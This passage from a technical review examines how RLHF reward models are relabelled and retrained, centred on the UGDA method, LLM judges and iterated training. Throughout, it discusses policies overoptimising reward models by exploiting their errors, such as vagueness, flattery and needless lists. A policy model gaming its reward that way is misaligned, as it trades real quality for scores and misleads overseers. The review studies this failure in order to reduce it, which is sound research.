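2. Read off the scores 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way up the list.
3. Replace rating k with the k-th of these five scores.
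4. Add a little random noise.

In symbols, the new target for member i is

Rᵢ(x, y) = Qᵢ(k) + ε,

where Qᵢ(k) is the k-th cut point and ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0. Sun and colleagues write its spread as 0.01, which by the usual convention is a variance, so the standard deviation is 0.1.

Suppose the first member's cut points are −1.2, −0.3, 0.4, 1.1 and 2.6. A rating of 4 becomes a score of about 1.1, which usually falls between 0.9 and 1.3 after noise is added. That member gave Sample E, the fluent answer with a false claim, a score of 0.6. A rating of 2 gives the sample a new target of about −0.3, and retraining lowers its score by about 0.9.

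If another member's scores are all 3 points higher, its cut points are 1.8, 2.7, 3.4, 4.1 and 5.6, and the same rating of 2 becomes 2.7. The purpose of the conversion is that neither member has to shift its whole scale to fit the new labels. But the offset between them remains, so a second round of selection by raw variance would still count it as disagreement.

The conversion also discards the member's ordering of responses that receive the same rating. If the member scored two responses 0.5 and 1.0 and both get a 4, both targets are 1.1 plus noise, so the noise alone determines which is higher. Each target is also set at the top of its band, so a rating of 4 raises a response scored 0.5 by 0.6 before noise, even though its score was already in the fourth band.

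Rating 5 has a worse version of this problem, because its cut point is the highest score the member gave to any sample. That score may well belong to a response the member badly overrates. If one such response had scored 6.0, every response rated 5 would get a target of about 6.0 instead of 2.6. Using the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the scores would fix both problems.

The new ratings cannot correct the overall scale either, because every target comes from the member's existing scores. If those scores were all 2 points too high, a rating of 4 would become 3.1. A constant error doesn't affect which response the policy learns to prefer, but an error in the spread matters. With the cut points above, responses rated 1 and 5 end up 3.8 points apart, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 98% of people would prefer the better one. If the member's scores were a tenth as far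 apart, the gap would be 0.38 and the prediction only 59%. Labellers might prefer a 5 to a 1 almost every time, but the conversion cannot use that information. Small gaps also make the KL penalty relatively stronger, so the policy would learn less from the same ratings.

The published formula has a smaller inconsistency. It takes the cut points from scores with the KL penalty applied, but the reward models learn to predict scores without the penalty. This tends to make the targets slightly too low.

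### Ratings or preference pairs

Alternatively, a labeller can choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. This requires a second response, but the labels don't need to be converted to reward scores because the Bradley–Terry loss uses them directly.

Comparing responses in pairs can also reveal differences that separate ratings miss. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested both formats with GPT-5 as the judge on 7,000 pairs of responses. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied, partly because it used only about 20 different scores. When it compared the responses directly, 3.9% tied. With ties counted as half right, direct comparison raised accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%. Among the pairs that had tied only because of the separate scores, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate, ranging from 66.3%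 where the difference in quality was small to 94.1% where it was large. However, in a stricter test with four responses per prompt that also counted the tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

UGDA's scale has only five steps. Given how often GPT-4 gives each rating, two unrelated responses would tie about 20% of the time, and two responses to the same prompt would probably tie more often.

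A rating also mixes the quality of the response with the difficulty of the prompt. In Landesberg's main test, with 5,000 prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning depends on the correlation within prompts, since the policy has to learn which answer to a given prompt is better. If UGDA's ratings behave similarly, its reward models will partly learn to score answers to easy prompts highly, which doesn't help the policy. Differences in prompt difficulty could also explain some of the 87% match between people and GPT-4.

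Ratings do have one real advantage: they can compare responses to different prompts, which pairs from a single prompt cannot.

Forced choices can also look more informative than they are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 on a 10-point scale, yet it still picked winners when asked to compare them. On many questions with tiny score gaps, its pick changed between repetitions. *TrustJudge* (2025) found that a judge may prefer the response it scored lower, and that its choices can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. According to research summarised in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges are more sensitive to superficial traits such as length and tone when comparing responses, but easier to fool with adversarial responses when scoring them singly.

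How much does this inconsistency matter? Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that most of it is cheap. If Δ is the true gap between two responses, reversing the verdict changes the log-likelihood of the label by

log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ.

The penalty for a wrong verdict equals the gap between the two items, whether that gap is 0.1 or 3. Six language models compared pairs of school texts by how easy they were to understand, and pairs of student essays by quality, seeing each pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of pairs in the closest quarter and 96% in the furthest. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the accuracy of the final ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

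For relabelling, the most harmful mistakes are wrong verdicts on pairs that differ a lot in quality but on which the ensemble members disagree because the responses are unfamiliar. Showing the judge each pair in both orders helps to find unstable verdicts. *SCOPE* (2026) combines the probabilities from the two orders into a measure of the judge's uncertainty, so that the judge can abstain on ambiguous pairs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges were more consistent when they wrote down their criteria once per question and reused them for every pair of answers.

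### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The most direct test of an AI judge on uncertain samples is *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Its reward model reads two responses together and predicts the difference in reward between them. The model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned from 6,766 human preference pairs. Because it never scores a response on its own, the offset problem does not arise. Its uncertainty about a pair is

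u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ),

where φ is a vector of 4,096 features computed from the model's final layer, λ is set to 10, and Σ plays the same part as H⁻¹ in the Bayesian linear head. For familiar pairs u is close to 1, and it grows for unfamiliar ones.

If u is at or below a threshold, the method keeps the reward model's prediction. Above it, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, compares the two responses and labels one as better or the pair as a tie. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a win became a reward difference of 2, a loss −2 and a tie 0. A difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that people would prefer the winner. Unlike UGDA's cut points, these values don't depend on the reward model's scores.

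The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks as the threshold falls and the judge receives more pairs. In the control, the judge received the same number of pairs, chosen at random.

| Threshold | RewardBench: judge calls | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs | RM-Bench: judge calls | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | 0 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.45 | 58 | 88.0% | 87.2% | 242 | 68.7% | 68.5% |
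| 1.40 | 274 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 1,285 | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 719 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 3,188 | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 1,270 | 91.6% | 89.1% | 5,270 | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All pairs | 2,985 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 11,943 | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending the judge the 44% of pairs where the reward model was most uncertain raised accuracy by 13.9 percentage points. The judge must therefore have been about 32 points more accurate than the reward model on those pairs (13.9/0.44). On the other 56%, it was about 11 points more accurate. These figures are rough because the benchmark's averages weight each category equally, but they show that the judge's advantage was larger where the reward model was more uncertain.

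The judge still made many mistakes on difficult pairs. RM-Bench has a hard subset that tests whether a model can judge responses correctly despite an attractive style. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 78.9% of those pairs, compared with 94.0% of the easy ones. The reward model was right on only 44.9% of the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. Relabelling similar samples with this judge would improve on the existing scores, but about one label in five would be wrong.

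During reinforcement learning, the judge's verdicts affect only the policy's updates. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage (how strongly the update favours it) is its average reward difference from the other three. If the judge prefers a response to one of the others, which counts as a difference of 2, and the reward model predicts differences of 0.5 and −0.2 from the remaining two, its advantage is (2 + 0.5 − 0.2)/3, or about 0.77. Because the reward models don't learn from the new labels, the experiment provides evidence about the judge and the choice of pairs, but not about the effect of such training.

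The policy, also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 19,456 prompts. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, was 28.1% without the judge.

| Calls on uncertain pairs | Win rate | Calls on random pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,668 | 28.9% | 7,523 | 26.5% |
| 10,522 | 28.9% | 10,854 | 27.7% |
| 21,363 | 29.8% | 20,474 | 28.5% |

At the largest budget, about 18% of all pairs went to the judge. The margins of error are around 2 points, so no single comparison is convincing, but choosing by uncertainty came out ahead at all three budgets. It also came out ahead on AlpacaEval, another test of instruction following. On MT-Bench, random choice scored slightly higher at the smallest budget, with 7.71 against 7.65.

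### Errors that judges and reward models share

A judge can be more accurate than the reward models overall and still repeat the errors that the policy exploits. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models and three language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then chose between the two versions. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority view served as the reference.

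The reward models and the judge models both chose vague answers more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs, and vagueness was one of the features on which the judges differed most from people. If a policy has learned to write vague answers, relabelling them with one of these judges may confirm the reward model's high scores for them.

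Relabelling could also teach the reward models to favour flattery, an error they didn't have before. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, around half the time, but the judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time.

A stronger judge will make fewer errors, but its remaining errors may be less independent of other models' errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct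 whenever it would have given the same one. An AI labeller that grades a weaker policy is in the same position. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to open-ended answers, but Rao and Callison-Burch's judges also repeated most of a decision model's confident mistakes.

The best evidence on where AI labels need human correction comes from Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, the dataset that UGDA uses. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the pairs, and its choices matched human choices 74.7% of the time. That is well below the 87% match in UGDA's ratings, even though GPT-4o is the newer model. The two figures measure different things, though. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so an obviously easy or harmful prompt doesn't help the labeller choose between them. Labelling pairs is therefore the harder test, and it is closer to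 what reinforcement learning needs.

They then trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and ranked the pairs by its margin in favour of the response GPT-4o had chosen. GPT-4o's labels were wrong most often where this margin was small or negative. Over several rounds of retraining, they replaced labels in that region with human ones, which raised accuracy to 89.6% with human labels for only 6% of the dataset. The same number of human labels on random pairs brought only a slight improvement.

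The result also depended on how the reward model used the human labels. Xu and colleagues repeated each human-labelled pair several times in the training data and left out AI-labelled pairs with doubtful margins. In a five-round test, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% with both steps. Without them, it rose only to 75.8%, as the few correct labels had little effect while the wrong ones remained in the data.

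UGDA could use a similar check, in which people review the selected samples whose GPT-4 rating is furthest from the ensemble's ranking, such as a response that the reward models place in the top fifth but GPT-4 rates 1. Either the reward models or GPT-4 must be badly wrong about such a sample, so a human judgement of it is more useful than one of a sample where they agree. The check would miss vague answers that GPT-4 and the reward models all overrate, so the random audit described earlier would still be needed.

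## Retraining the reward models and the policy

Once every rating has a value on each reward model's scale, UGDA trains the reward models on these values and then trains the policy against those models. Sun and colleagues run this cycle once. They leave open several choices that matter if the cycle repeats, such as what to do with the old preference pairs and which version of the policy to start from.

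### The squared-error update

For member i, the loss is the average over the relabelled samples of

(Rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y))²,

where Rᵢ is the converted rating and rᵢ is the member's current score. Each member trains separately, towards its own targets. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score is 2(rᵢ − Rᵢ). For Sample E, the fluent answer with a false claim, the first member's score of 0.6 and target of −0.3 give a derivative of 1.8, which shrinks to zero as the score approaches the target.

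UGDA first trained its reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, and it could have continued with that loss on new pairs, including pairs built from ratings. For example, if two stored responses to one prompt have ratings of 4 and 2, the first becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one. The loss pushes their scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(margin), where the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The strength is 0.55 when the margin is −0.2 and 0.05 when it is 3. It never exceeds 1, and it never reaches zero, so the loss sets no final value for either score.

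Squared error has no such ceiling, so a mistaken rating has more influence. Suppose GPT-4 gives a 1 to a response that the first member scored 2.6. The target is −1.2 and the derivative is 7.6, about four times as large as for Sample E. A derivative this large helps when the reward model was badly wrong, but it does harm when the error was in GPT-4's rating. A loss that grows linearly beyond a certain gap, such as the Huber loss, would limit the harm. Sun and colleagues do not compare squared error with either alternative.

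Their loss also leaves out the original preference pairs. A member that trains only on relabelled samples may become less accurate on ordinary responses, because nothing in the loss holds those scores in place. Adding the old pairs would give

L = L_BT(old pairs) + λ · L_sq(new ratings),

where λ sets the balance between the Bradley–Terry loss and the squared error.

Finally, UGDA trains the policy on the mean score of the refined reward models, minus the usual KL penalty. The paper describes this step in one place as further fine-tuning the policy and in another as training a new policy. If training continues from the policy's earlier weights instead of restarting from the supervised model, the policy keeps any bad behavior it has already learned.

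### What retraining does to disagreement

Retraining should reduce the reward models' disagreement on the relabelled samples whether or not the labels are right. This is an inference from the form of the update, since Sun and colleagues do not report the variance after retraining.

Sample E shows why. Its scores of 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.14. Suppose the three members' targets are −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 for a rating of 2, and 1.1, 1.3 and 1.2 for a rating of 4. If the labeller notices the false claim and gives a 2, the scores move to the first set of targets and their variance falls to 0.007. If the labeller misses it and gives a 4, the scores move to the second set and the variance also falls to 0.007, but all three members now overrate the answer by the same 1.4 points.

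The Bayesian linear head from RewardUQ's comparison gives an exact version of this result for preference pairs. Let d be the difference between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses, and let s = dᵀH⁻¹d be the squared uncertainty about their margin. Training on the pair adds ddᵀ to H, and the squared uncertainty becomes

dᵀ(H + ddᵀ)⁻¹d = s / (1 + s).

If s was 4, it falls to 0.8. Swapping the labels turns d into −d, which leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so a wrong label reduces the uncertainty just as much as a correct one. Ensembles of neural networks do not follow this formula exactly, but they have the same weakness because every member learns from the same label.

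A fall in disagreement is therefore no evidence that retraining has worked. A better test is to hold back some of the new labels, say a tenth, and check whether the retrained members predict them more accurately than the old members did. Wrong labels would also be hard to find in a second round. The members now agree on those samples and probably on similar ones, so a filter that selects by variance would miss them.

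### Repeating the cycle

The most careful study of repeated rounds tests the choices that UGDA leaves open, although it does not select samples by disagreement. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a collection for testing methods that learn from human feedback, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. They then trained a new reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters on these choices, always starting from the same base model. The policy had 410 million parameters and trained for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that most RLHF work uses. Nearly all results are averages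 over eight random seeds.

| Choice | Options | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds |
| Reward | Latest reward model; mean or minimum over all rounds' models; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Policy's starting point | Supervised model; latest policy; a point between earlier policies | Supervised model |

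More rounds helped, whichever data the reward model trained on. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the supervised model still had positive gold scores at that divergence. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of rewards from the learned and gold models, and found a mismatch that was only partly visible in the average scores. In every round, this mismatch grew again late in training as the policy moved away from the responses in the preference data.

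Training the reward models on the pairs from all rounds gave the highest gold scores, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. This requires more computation but no extra labels. Over four rounds, the reward models train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, or 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 if each round uses only the latest pairs. A sample of 1,000 pairs from all rounds did slightly better than the latest 1,000 but not as well as the full set. Including every instruction exactly once in the sample made little difference, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than its coverage of the instructions.

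Combining reward models from different rounds was a poor substitute for combining their data. With 70-million-parameter models, the mean score was no better than the latest model's score. With 160-million-parameter models, the mean and the minimum both improved and came close to training on all the data by the fourth round. Unlike the members of UGDA's ensembles, the members of these ensembles were trained on different policies' responses, and a plain mean gives a first-round model that was never trained on the latest policy's responses the same weight as the newest model.

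The policy's starting point had the most dramatic effect. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, partly because long training had left their outputs with too little variety for further learning. Policies that trained on the same kind of data but restarted from the supervised model improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, in which the new starting weights are

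(1 − η) · (previous starting weights) + η · (previous final weights).

With η = 0 the policy restarts from the supervised model, and with η = 1 it continues from the latest policy. Intermediate values of η gave steady improvement, especially with the larger reward model, but did not fix runs that had already overoptimised badly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's earlier calculation also predicts diminishing returns from refreshing the reward model. The extra gain from k rounds is b · d · log k, which is 0.69 · b · d for two rounds, 1.10 · b · d for three and 1.39 · b · d for four. But the calculation assumes that each round continues from the previous round's final policy, and that version failed here.

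For UGDA, these results support keeping the original preference pairs and restarting the policy from the supervised model. The models were small and the gold model's labels were consistent, so the number of useful rounds may differ with people or GPT-4 as labellers. The disadvantage of restarting is that each round must repeat all the reinforcement learning, and the policy cannot build on good behaviour it learned earlier.

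### When updates make the reward model worse

UGDA retrains its reward models only after the policy has finished training. Other methods, including Asghari and colleagues', update the reward model while the policy is still learning, which keeps it closer to the policy's current responses but leaves less time to notice errors. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that updating the reward model during training can go badly wrong. They trained language models to solve maths problems and used an automatic checker to mark the final answers. Their reward model learned from these marks to estimate, at each point in a solution, how likely the solution was to end in the correct answer.

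Using Llama-3.2-1B, the paper compares freezing the reward model with several ways of updating it on the policy's new solutions. Under the simplest updates, the reward model's accuracy soon collapsed towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with the frozen model. The paper attributes this to an imbalance between correct and incorrect solutions. If the policy solves an easy problem almost every time, a reward model can achieve a low loss by giving every solution to that problem a high score, without learning to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Labelling errors cannot explain the collapse, because the labels were correct.

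Two corrections prevented this. Let μ be the share of the policy's solutions to a problem that are correct. One correction gives each correct solution a weight of 1 − μ and each wrong one a weight of μ. If seven of eight solutions are correct, μ is 0.875. The seven correct solutions then have a total weight of 7 × 0.125 = 0.875, the same as the single wrong one. The other correction adds

log(μ / (1 − μ))

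to the reward model's score before turning it into a probability. In the example this is log 7, or 1.95, so a score of zero already predicts an 87.5% chance of success. The reward model then only has to learn which solutions are better or worse than usual for that problem. Either correction was enough to make updating worthwhile, and using both worked best.

The collapse did not happen with Qwen3-0.6B. Its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 11.6% before reinforcement learning to 15.4% with unbalanced updates and 16.7% with balanced ones. The experiments used exact marks on maths problems, not preferences, so they show that the danger exists but not how common it is in RLHF.

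UGDA's squared error allows a similar shortcut. If most of the relabelled responses to a certain kind of prompt deserve lower scores, an ensemble member can reduce its loss by lowering all its scores for such prompts, without ranking the responses any better. GPT-4's ratings were spread fairly evenly over the five levels but could still be skewed for some kinds of prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss rules out this shortcut because it depends only on score differences.

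### Reweighting the old preference pairs

New labels are expensive, and several methods try to keep the reward model accurate without them. Of these, Ackermann and colleagues' off-policy correction has the strongest theoretical basis. It keeps the original human labels but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce.

The distribution shift also makes the policy's updates wrong on average, because reinforcement learning uses the reward model to compute them. Ordinary RLHF is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning that it may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data and training.

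The remedy comes from a standard identity. An average over one distribution equals a weighted average over another, if each example's weight is the ratio of its probabilities under the two. For a preference pair, the weight is

w = [π(chosen | x) · π(rejected | x)] / [π₀(chosen | x) · π₀(rejected | x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the supervised model. The probability that a person prefers the chosen response appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, because it does not depend on which model wrote the responses. If the chosen response has become three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss with each pair multiplied by its weight.

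With enough data, this gives the right reward model for the current policy, but the amount needed can be enormous. Let W be the largest weight, N the number of pairs and C the largest possible loss on one pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

4W · ℜ + W · C · √(2 · log(2/δ) / N),

where ℜ measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as N grows. Because W multiplies the whole bound, a largest weight of 10 means 100 times as many pairs are needed to make the second term as small as it would be with a largest weight of 1. Weights for text can be far larger than that. If each word of a 100-word response has become 5% more likely, the response has become 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, times as likely. A pair of such responses would have a weight of about 17,000.

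Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in their language model experiments. They also limit the weights by comparing the policy with a mixture of the two models. Flattening alone turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01, and a pair that has become e²⁰⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.82. In practice, then, the reward model trains on a distribution much closer to the old data than the theory requires.

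In the experiments, off-policy correction retrained the reward model after every 100,000 policy samples. The win rate was how often a gold reward model scored the policy's summaries above reference summaries. With Pythia 1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 62.9%, while off-policy correction reached 71.4% with two stages of training and 73.6% with three. The three-stage version used the same number of policy samples as PPO. These win rates are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. The three-stage version also beat ordinary reinforcement learning with Qwen 2.5 1.5B (89.6% against 80.5%) and Pythia 6.9B (79.8% against 64.9%). On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points.

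It is less clear how much of this comes from the reweighting, because the method also changes the KL penalty. After each stage, the penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the supervised model, which lets the policy move further. A separate single-seed test added the changes one at a time.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its optimiser and reward forecasts reset | 60.0% |
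| PPO with the new KL penalty and the old reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Reweighting adds between 1.1 and 4.2 points, depending on which version of the full method is the fairer comparison. Differences of a few points may be noise, because in another single-seed test, raising the flattening power from 0.001 to 0.003 lowered the win rate from 74.3% to 70.0%, and raising the power further to 0.01 returned the win rate to 74.3%. Simply weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not match the full method, so moving the reference point seems to help in its own right.

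UGDA could apply the reweighting to its old preference pairs, so that the most relevant pairs count for more alongside the new labels. This requires knowing how likely the supervised model was to generate each response, which is impossible if the pairs came from unknown models, as they often do in public datasets.

### Training on the policy's samples without new labels

Other methods train the reward model on new policy samples but generate the labels automatically. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) introduced an early example for language models, Reward Learning on Policy (RLP). One version draws ten responses to each prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, its highest-scoring response becomes the chosen half of a new pair, and a random response from another group becomes the rejected half.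 The other version adds a term to the loss that makes the reward model represent two responses to the same prompt similarly, on the theory that what they share is what matters for the task. This version creates no new preferences.

Both versions keep the human preference pairs and restart the policy from the supervised model. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, people preferred the PPO policy's answers over those of a reference model 55.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the grouping method and 56.5% for the other version. The improvement is uncertain because, with 805 test instructions, each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. When Ackermann and colleagues implemented the grouping method for summarisation, it won 57.1% of comparisons, while PPO won 62.9%, and the grouping method's results varied widely between seeds.

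Another risk is that the retrained policy may write needless lists. In an example from the RLP paper, the policies were asked which drawers to have for clothes. The supervised and PPO policies each answered in a paragraph, while both RLP policies wrote bulleted lists, and the grouping method's list included a drawer for cleaning supplies. One example proves little, but Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models encouraged needless lists.

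*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) labels preference pairs by which policy produced each response. After each policy update, it marks the new policy's response to a prompt as chosen and the old policy's response as rejected. It drops pairs in which the current reward model prefers the old response by more than the standard deviation of its scores. It keeps pairs with a smaller preference for the old response, to stop the reward model from fitting the new policy too closely.

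The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for three rounds of DPO with a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, entirely because of a 9.3-point gain in the reasoning category. Safety did not change, and a small gain on hard chat questions cancelled a small loss on ordinary ones.

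Shi and colleagues also found that the new pairs work best when combined with older ones. Their full method mixed the new pairs with pairs from the first policy update, which the original reward model had labelled. Training only on the older pairs lowered the policy's results by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.5 on Arena-Hard. Training only on the new pairs hurt the policy less but slightly weakened the reward model. These findings agree with Wolf and colleagues' results on keeping old data.

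Mutual-Taught's weak point is its assumption that newer responses are better. Once a policy overoptimises, its newer responses score higher but are worse, and the method would train the reward model to prefer them. The checks against this, including the choice of which policy checkpoint to keep, all use the same reward model. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimisation may occur if the iterations continue indefinitely.

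*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, the newest of these methods. SAVE gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. It treats responses that score above this prediction as good and those below it as bad, and trains the reward model to push the two groups further apart. Early in training, SAVE ignores responses that score close to the predicted average, then gradually includes them.

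The gains in reward model accuracy were small. The starting reward model, a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, averaged 76.0% on six benchmarks. SAVE raised this to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with a stronger one, while further training on existing preference data reached 76.4%. A new policy that trained against the best SAVE reward model won 54.2% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for one that trained against the original. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 33.9% and 30.2%. Language models judged the responses on both policy benchmarks.

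Similar methods of self-labelling failed. When Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted average with the actual average of each group of responses, accuracy fell to about 69%. When they instead paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, accuracy was almost unchanged, at 76.0% to 76.1%. They explain that the two responses may be equally good, for example when both are correct, so the reward model learns to exaggerate superficial differences between them.

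### What a new label can correct

None of these methods combines a judgement from outside the reward model with a response from the current policy.

| Method | Where the judgement comes from | Whose responses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy correction | People, before reinforcement learning | The supervised model's |
| RLP with grouping | The policy's most common answer and the reward model's scores | The trained policy's |
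| Mutual-Taught | The assumption that newer responses are better | The old and new policies' |
| SAVE | The reward model's own scores | The current policy's |
| Relabelling | A person or a stronger AI model | The current policy's |

Reweighting the old pairs can correct an error in the reward model if those pairs contain evidence against it. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' preference data contained some lists. If the policy starts writing lists more often, reweighting makes the pairs containing lists count for more, and the reward model can learn from them in which cases people liked a list. But if no old response is longer than 300 words, reweighting cannot teach the reward model how people would judge a 900-word response.

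As Afrin and Shihab's argument implies, labels from the reward model's own scores cannot reveal an error that all ensemble members share. Self-labelling can make a reward model more consistent and strengthen its correct distinctions, which may explain SAVE's gains, but it can strengthen the model's mistakes just as easily.

All three members overrate Sample F, the needless list. SAVE would probably label it a good response because its score is above average. Mutual-Taught would rank it above an earlier response in paragraph form if the policy had only recently started writing lists. If a person rated it 3, the first member's target would be about 0.4, well below that member's current score of 1.9, and the other members' targets would also be below their current scores. UGDA makes this correction only for samples chosen for relabelling, and its variance filter does not choose Sample F.

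## The full procedure tested on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Sun and colleagues ran the full UGDA procedure, from training the first reward models to retraining the policy, and compared the retrained policy with five baselines. The training data came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, in which people chose the better of two responses in conversations with an AI assistant.

### Models and baselines

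The policy was Gemma-7B, one of Google's open-weight language models. The experiment used reward models of two sizes, Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, in ensembles of three. Training capped text at 512 tokens (somewhat under 400 words), so the policy had little room for the very long answers that often come with overoptimisation.

Llama2-13B served as the gold reward model, but the paper does not explain how this model was trained to score responses. If it was trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller models, it may share some of their errors, and a policy that exploits those errors would still score well.

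The simplest baseline is the supervised model (SFT), with no reinforcement learning. PPO trains a policy in the usual way, and LCB and UWO lower the reward where ensemble members disagree. For a fairer comparison, Sun and colleagues also tested these three methods with new GPT-4 labels for a random 25% of the policy samples. The last baseline, Reward LoRAs Retraining (RLR), always uses such labels. It appears to be UGDA with random selection, though the paper doesn't say how it differs from PPO with the same labels.

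In the abstract, Sun and colleagues present UGDA as a way to improve the policy "without the costly human preference data collection", but they compare it only with methods that use GPT-4's labels or no new labels. Without a baseline that collects new human preference pairs, their central claim about cost is untested.

### Scores from the gold reward model

The table gives the average gold score of each policy's responses. Where there are two numbers, the second is the score when the relabelled samples were chosen at random. The supervised model scored 0.62 on the helpful test and 0.58 on the harmless test.

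| Method | 2B, helpful | 2B, harmless | 7B, helpful | 7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.74 → 0.71 |
| LCB | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.75 |
| UWO | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.73 → 0.68 | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| RLR | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| UGDA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

UGDA has the highest average score in every setting, beating RLR by 0.12 to 0.19. On the helpful test with 2B reward models, the variance across responses was 0.11 for UGDA and 0.18 for RLR. With these variances, if the scores are roughly normal, a random response from the UGDA policy would outscore a random one from the RLR policy about 60% of the time.

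Relabelling random samples changed the twelve scores for PPO, LCB and UWO by an average of only −0.01. Five rose, six fell and one stayed the same. The variance of the gold scores, which Sun and colleagues want to be low, rose in eleven of the twelve cases. GPT-4's ratings may be useful only on well-chosen samples, or retraining on the ratings may do some harm that cancels their benefit.

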